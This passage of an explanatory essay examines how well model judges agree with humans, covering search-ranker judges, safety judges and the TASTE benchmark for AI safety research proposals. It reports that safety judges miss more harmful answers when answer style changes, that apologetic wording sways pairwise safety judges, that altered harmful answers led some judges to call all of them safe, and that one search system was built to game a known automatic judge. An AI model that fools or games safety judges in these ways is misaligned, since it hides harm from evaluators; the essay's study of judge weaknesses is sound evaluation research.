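Taking the majority vote of all five judges didn't solve the problem either. The vote had a tau of 0.778, lower than each of the two best judges had alone.

Human labels are better used to find out which judge suits the task. They are most useful where the judges disagree, because answers that both judges rank the same way can't show which is closer to people. To compare two judges of AI-run experiments, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) selected tasks on which the judges disagreed. Human participants ranked the attempts without knowing which model had produced them. This method needs few labels to identify the judge that agrees more with people, but it doesn't show whether that judge's errors affect the compared systems equally.

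### Why a varied set of systems raises rank correlation

Some researchers validate a judge by the rank correlation between its ordering of systems and people's, rather than by agreement on single answers. The result depends heavily on which systems they include. Suppose five of ten systems are good and five are bad, and a judge always places the good ones above the bad ones but orders the systems within each group at random. Of the 45 pairs, 25 compare a good system with a bad one, and the judge gets all of those right. On average, it gets half of the other 20 right, so its expected Kendall's tau is (35 − 10)/45, or 0.56. But a developer is likely to be choosing among the five good systems, and for those alone the expected tau is zero.

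Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) raise this objection in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* against studies of judges for search engines. Those studies often include dozens of very different systems, whereas developers more often compare a few strong systems or two variants of one.

In Balog and colleagues' own experiment, though, adding a different kind of system lowered the correlation. They started with six artificial rankings of search results, one ordered perfectly by human relevance labels and five with deliberate mistakes. Three Gemini judges ordered these fairly well, with a tau of 0.60 on one dataset and 0.87 on another. When the researchers added a keyword-based search method and seven rankers built on language models, tau for the best judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fell to 0.08 and 0.14.

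The judges scored rankers built on language models much too high. On the first dataset, the perfect ranking scored 0.89 and a Gemini-based ranker 0.75 under human labels, but they scored 0.86 and 0.95 when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge. The human scores probably exaggerate the perfect ranking's lead, because the same labels were used to build that ranking and to score it. But the judges' bias was large enough to reverse the order of two kinds of system, and a test on either kind alone would have missed it.

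Agreement with people again only partly predicted how well a model judge ordered rankings. On the first dataset's four-point relevance scale, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a kappa of 0.27 and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro had 0.14, but both ordered the six artificial rankings equally well. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

A judge also becomes less reliable once people know how it works. Balog and colleagues describe a search system that Clarke and Dietz built to do well under a publicly known automatic judge. It came fifth in the automatic ranking of a competition and 28th when people judged.

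### Safety judges

Those comparisons didn't cover safety, where a judge's errors can easily differ between models because safety training also changes how a model writes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested commonly used safety judges and found that small changes, such as a different answer style, could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset.

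An effect of that size could make a change of style look like a gain in safety. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks succeed and the judge misses 10 per cent of the harmful answers, so the reported attack success rate is 36 per cent. The developer then retrains the model, which writes differently but is just as easy to attack. If the judge now misses 34 per cent of the harmful answers, the reported rate falls to about 26 per cent.

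Deliberate attacks on the judges had a larger effect. When Eiras and colleagues altered harmful answers to fool the judges, some judges classified every one as safe.

Judges that compare two answers have similar weaknesses. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models as judges of which answer was safer. Apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98 per cent. A model that apologises often could therefore win a safety comparison without being safer. Larger judges were not consistently harder to mislead, and combining several judges reduced the problem but did not remove it.

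Training a model can also change the data a judge scores. In the Jev experiment, Jev usually caught a smaller share of the harm that remained after training. In those cases, $t$ from the worked example was lower for the trained model than for the original, so comparing the two by Jev's own count would exaggerate the improvement. A developer can check for this by having people label a sample of answers from each model, including answers the judge passed as safe.

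Human labels are expensive, and even a good judge can replace only some of them. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, using it with a bias correction can replace at most half of the human labels. Developers testing their strongest model often face this limit because no better judge exists.

### Judging safety research

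People can usually check whether an answer is harmful, but the value of a research proposal is much harder to establish. Researchers who want AI to help choose safety projects therefore mostly have to judge it by its agreement with experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

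The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and reported strong confidence after the discussion. The judge model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60 per cent. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce, and the lowest scored about 41 per cent. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would score 77 per cent. They base this on how often the labels matched the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller.

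Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models that did no better than guessing, so general capability was not enough to make a good judge for this task. In Chatbot Arena, Opus and Sonnet agreed less with voters than the cheaper Haiku and Flash-Lite did. Their verdicts were not necessarily worse, since larger models may weigh correctness more and presentation less than casual voters do.

With only 92 pairs, chance can move a model's score by about ten percentage points in either direction, and the pairs are not fully independent because they reuse 50 proposals. TASTE can show that models fall short of the experts but can hardly rank models that score between 45 and 55 per cent. Capability also matters to some extent, since Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it was allowed to reason for longer.

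Some of the models' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability that a model gave to its preferred one by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to the question behind a proposal. Both the models and the researchers had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered that question. Yet when both proposals came from the same question, 42 per cent of the models' explanations suggested that the question had driven the choice. Removing the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

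Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the other 74 pairs. By subtraction, it was right on about a quarter of the 18 pairs, well below chance. A developer using it to choose among several answers to one research question would be relying on it for the kind of comparison it judged worst.

Model judges of other research are similarly unstable. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared three models' judgments with scientists' ratings of AI-written hypotheses. The models' verdicts changed considerably when the researchers swapped the order of two hypotheses, or asked which was worse instead of which was better. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (October 2026) reports that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts on novelty.

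### Noisy human labels

One objection to TASTE is that its experts barely agreed with each other. Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement was clearly above chance only after discussion, and only for judgements made with strong confidence. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but more came from different expectations about what would work or from weighing a project's importance, tractability and novelty differently.

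In the discussion of the post announcing *TASTE*, one reader pointed out that the researchers could talk to each other and the models could not. An author accepted in reply that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader thought neither side had enough time, estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models could not search the web.

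A simple model shows how much noisy labels could matter. Suppose every pair has a truly better proposal and each expert identifies it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which gives $q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\right)$ for experts who do better than guessing. If $a$ is 0.77, $q$ is about 0.87, so even a perfect judge would match the labels only 87 per cent of the time. With the original agreement of 53 per cent, a perfect judge would score just 62 per cent, and the test would be almost useless.

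On the final benchmark, however, label noise explains little of the gap. By the same calculation, a judge that matches the labels 60 per cent of the time picks the better proposal about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the experts. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but experts may share a mistaken view. When experts disagree because they value different things, there may be no single right answer.

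Noise is also a problem in Chatbot Arena, where only one user votes on each comparison. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the voter in 15.8 per cent of the comparisons where none of them called a tie. If their disagreements were independent, all three would have disagreed with the voter in only 3.5 per cent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have picked the worse answer. When the comparisons are combined for each pair of systems, the noise in single votes averages out, and the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23. Han and Kim therefore think voter noise probably contributes a good deal to the shared disagreements.

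Random noise in human labels lowers every judge's score and makes good judges harder to tell from bad ones, but it doesn't favour any of them. A consistent bias is worse because, as with reward models, it gives an advantage to judges with the same bias.

Models that judge research proposals can also be scored against experimental results instead of expert labels. Baig and colleagues mention earlier studies that measured research judgement this way, and *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on their judgement about experimental research. A model that is poor at predicting what experts like could still be good at predicting what will work. But many safety questions, such as how a future model would behave, can't yet be settled by experiment. The *TASTE* author who replied to readers is unsure whether good judgement on questions with measurable results will carry over to questions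 without them.
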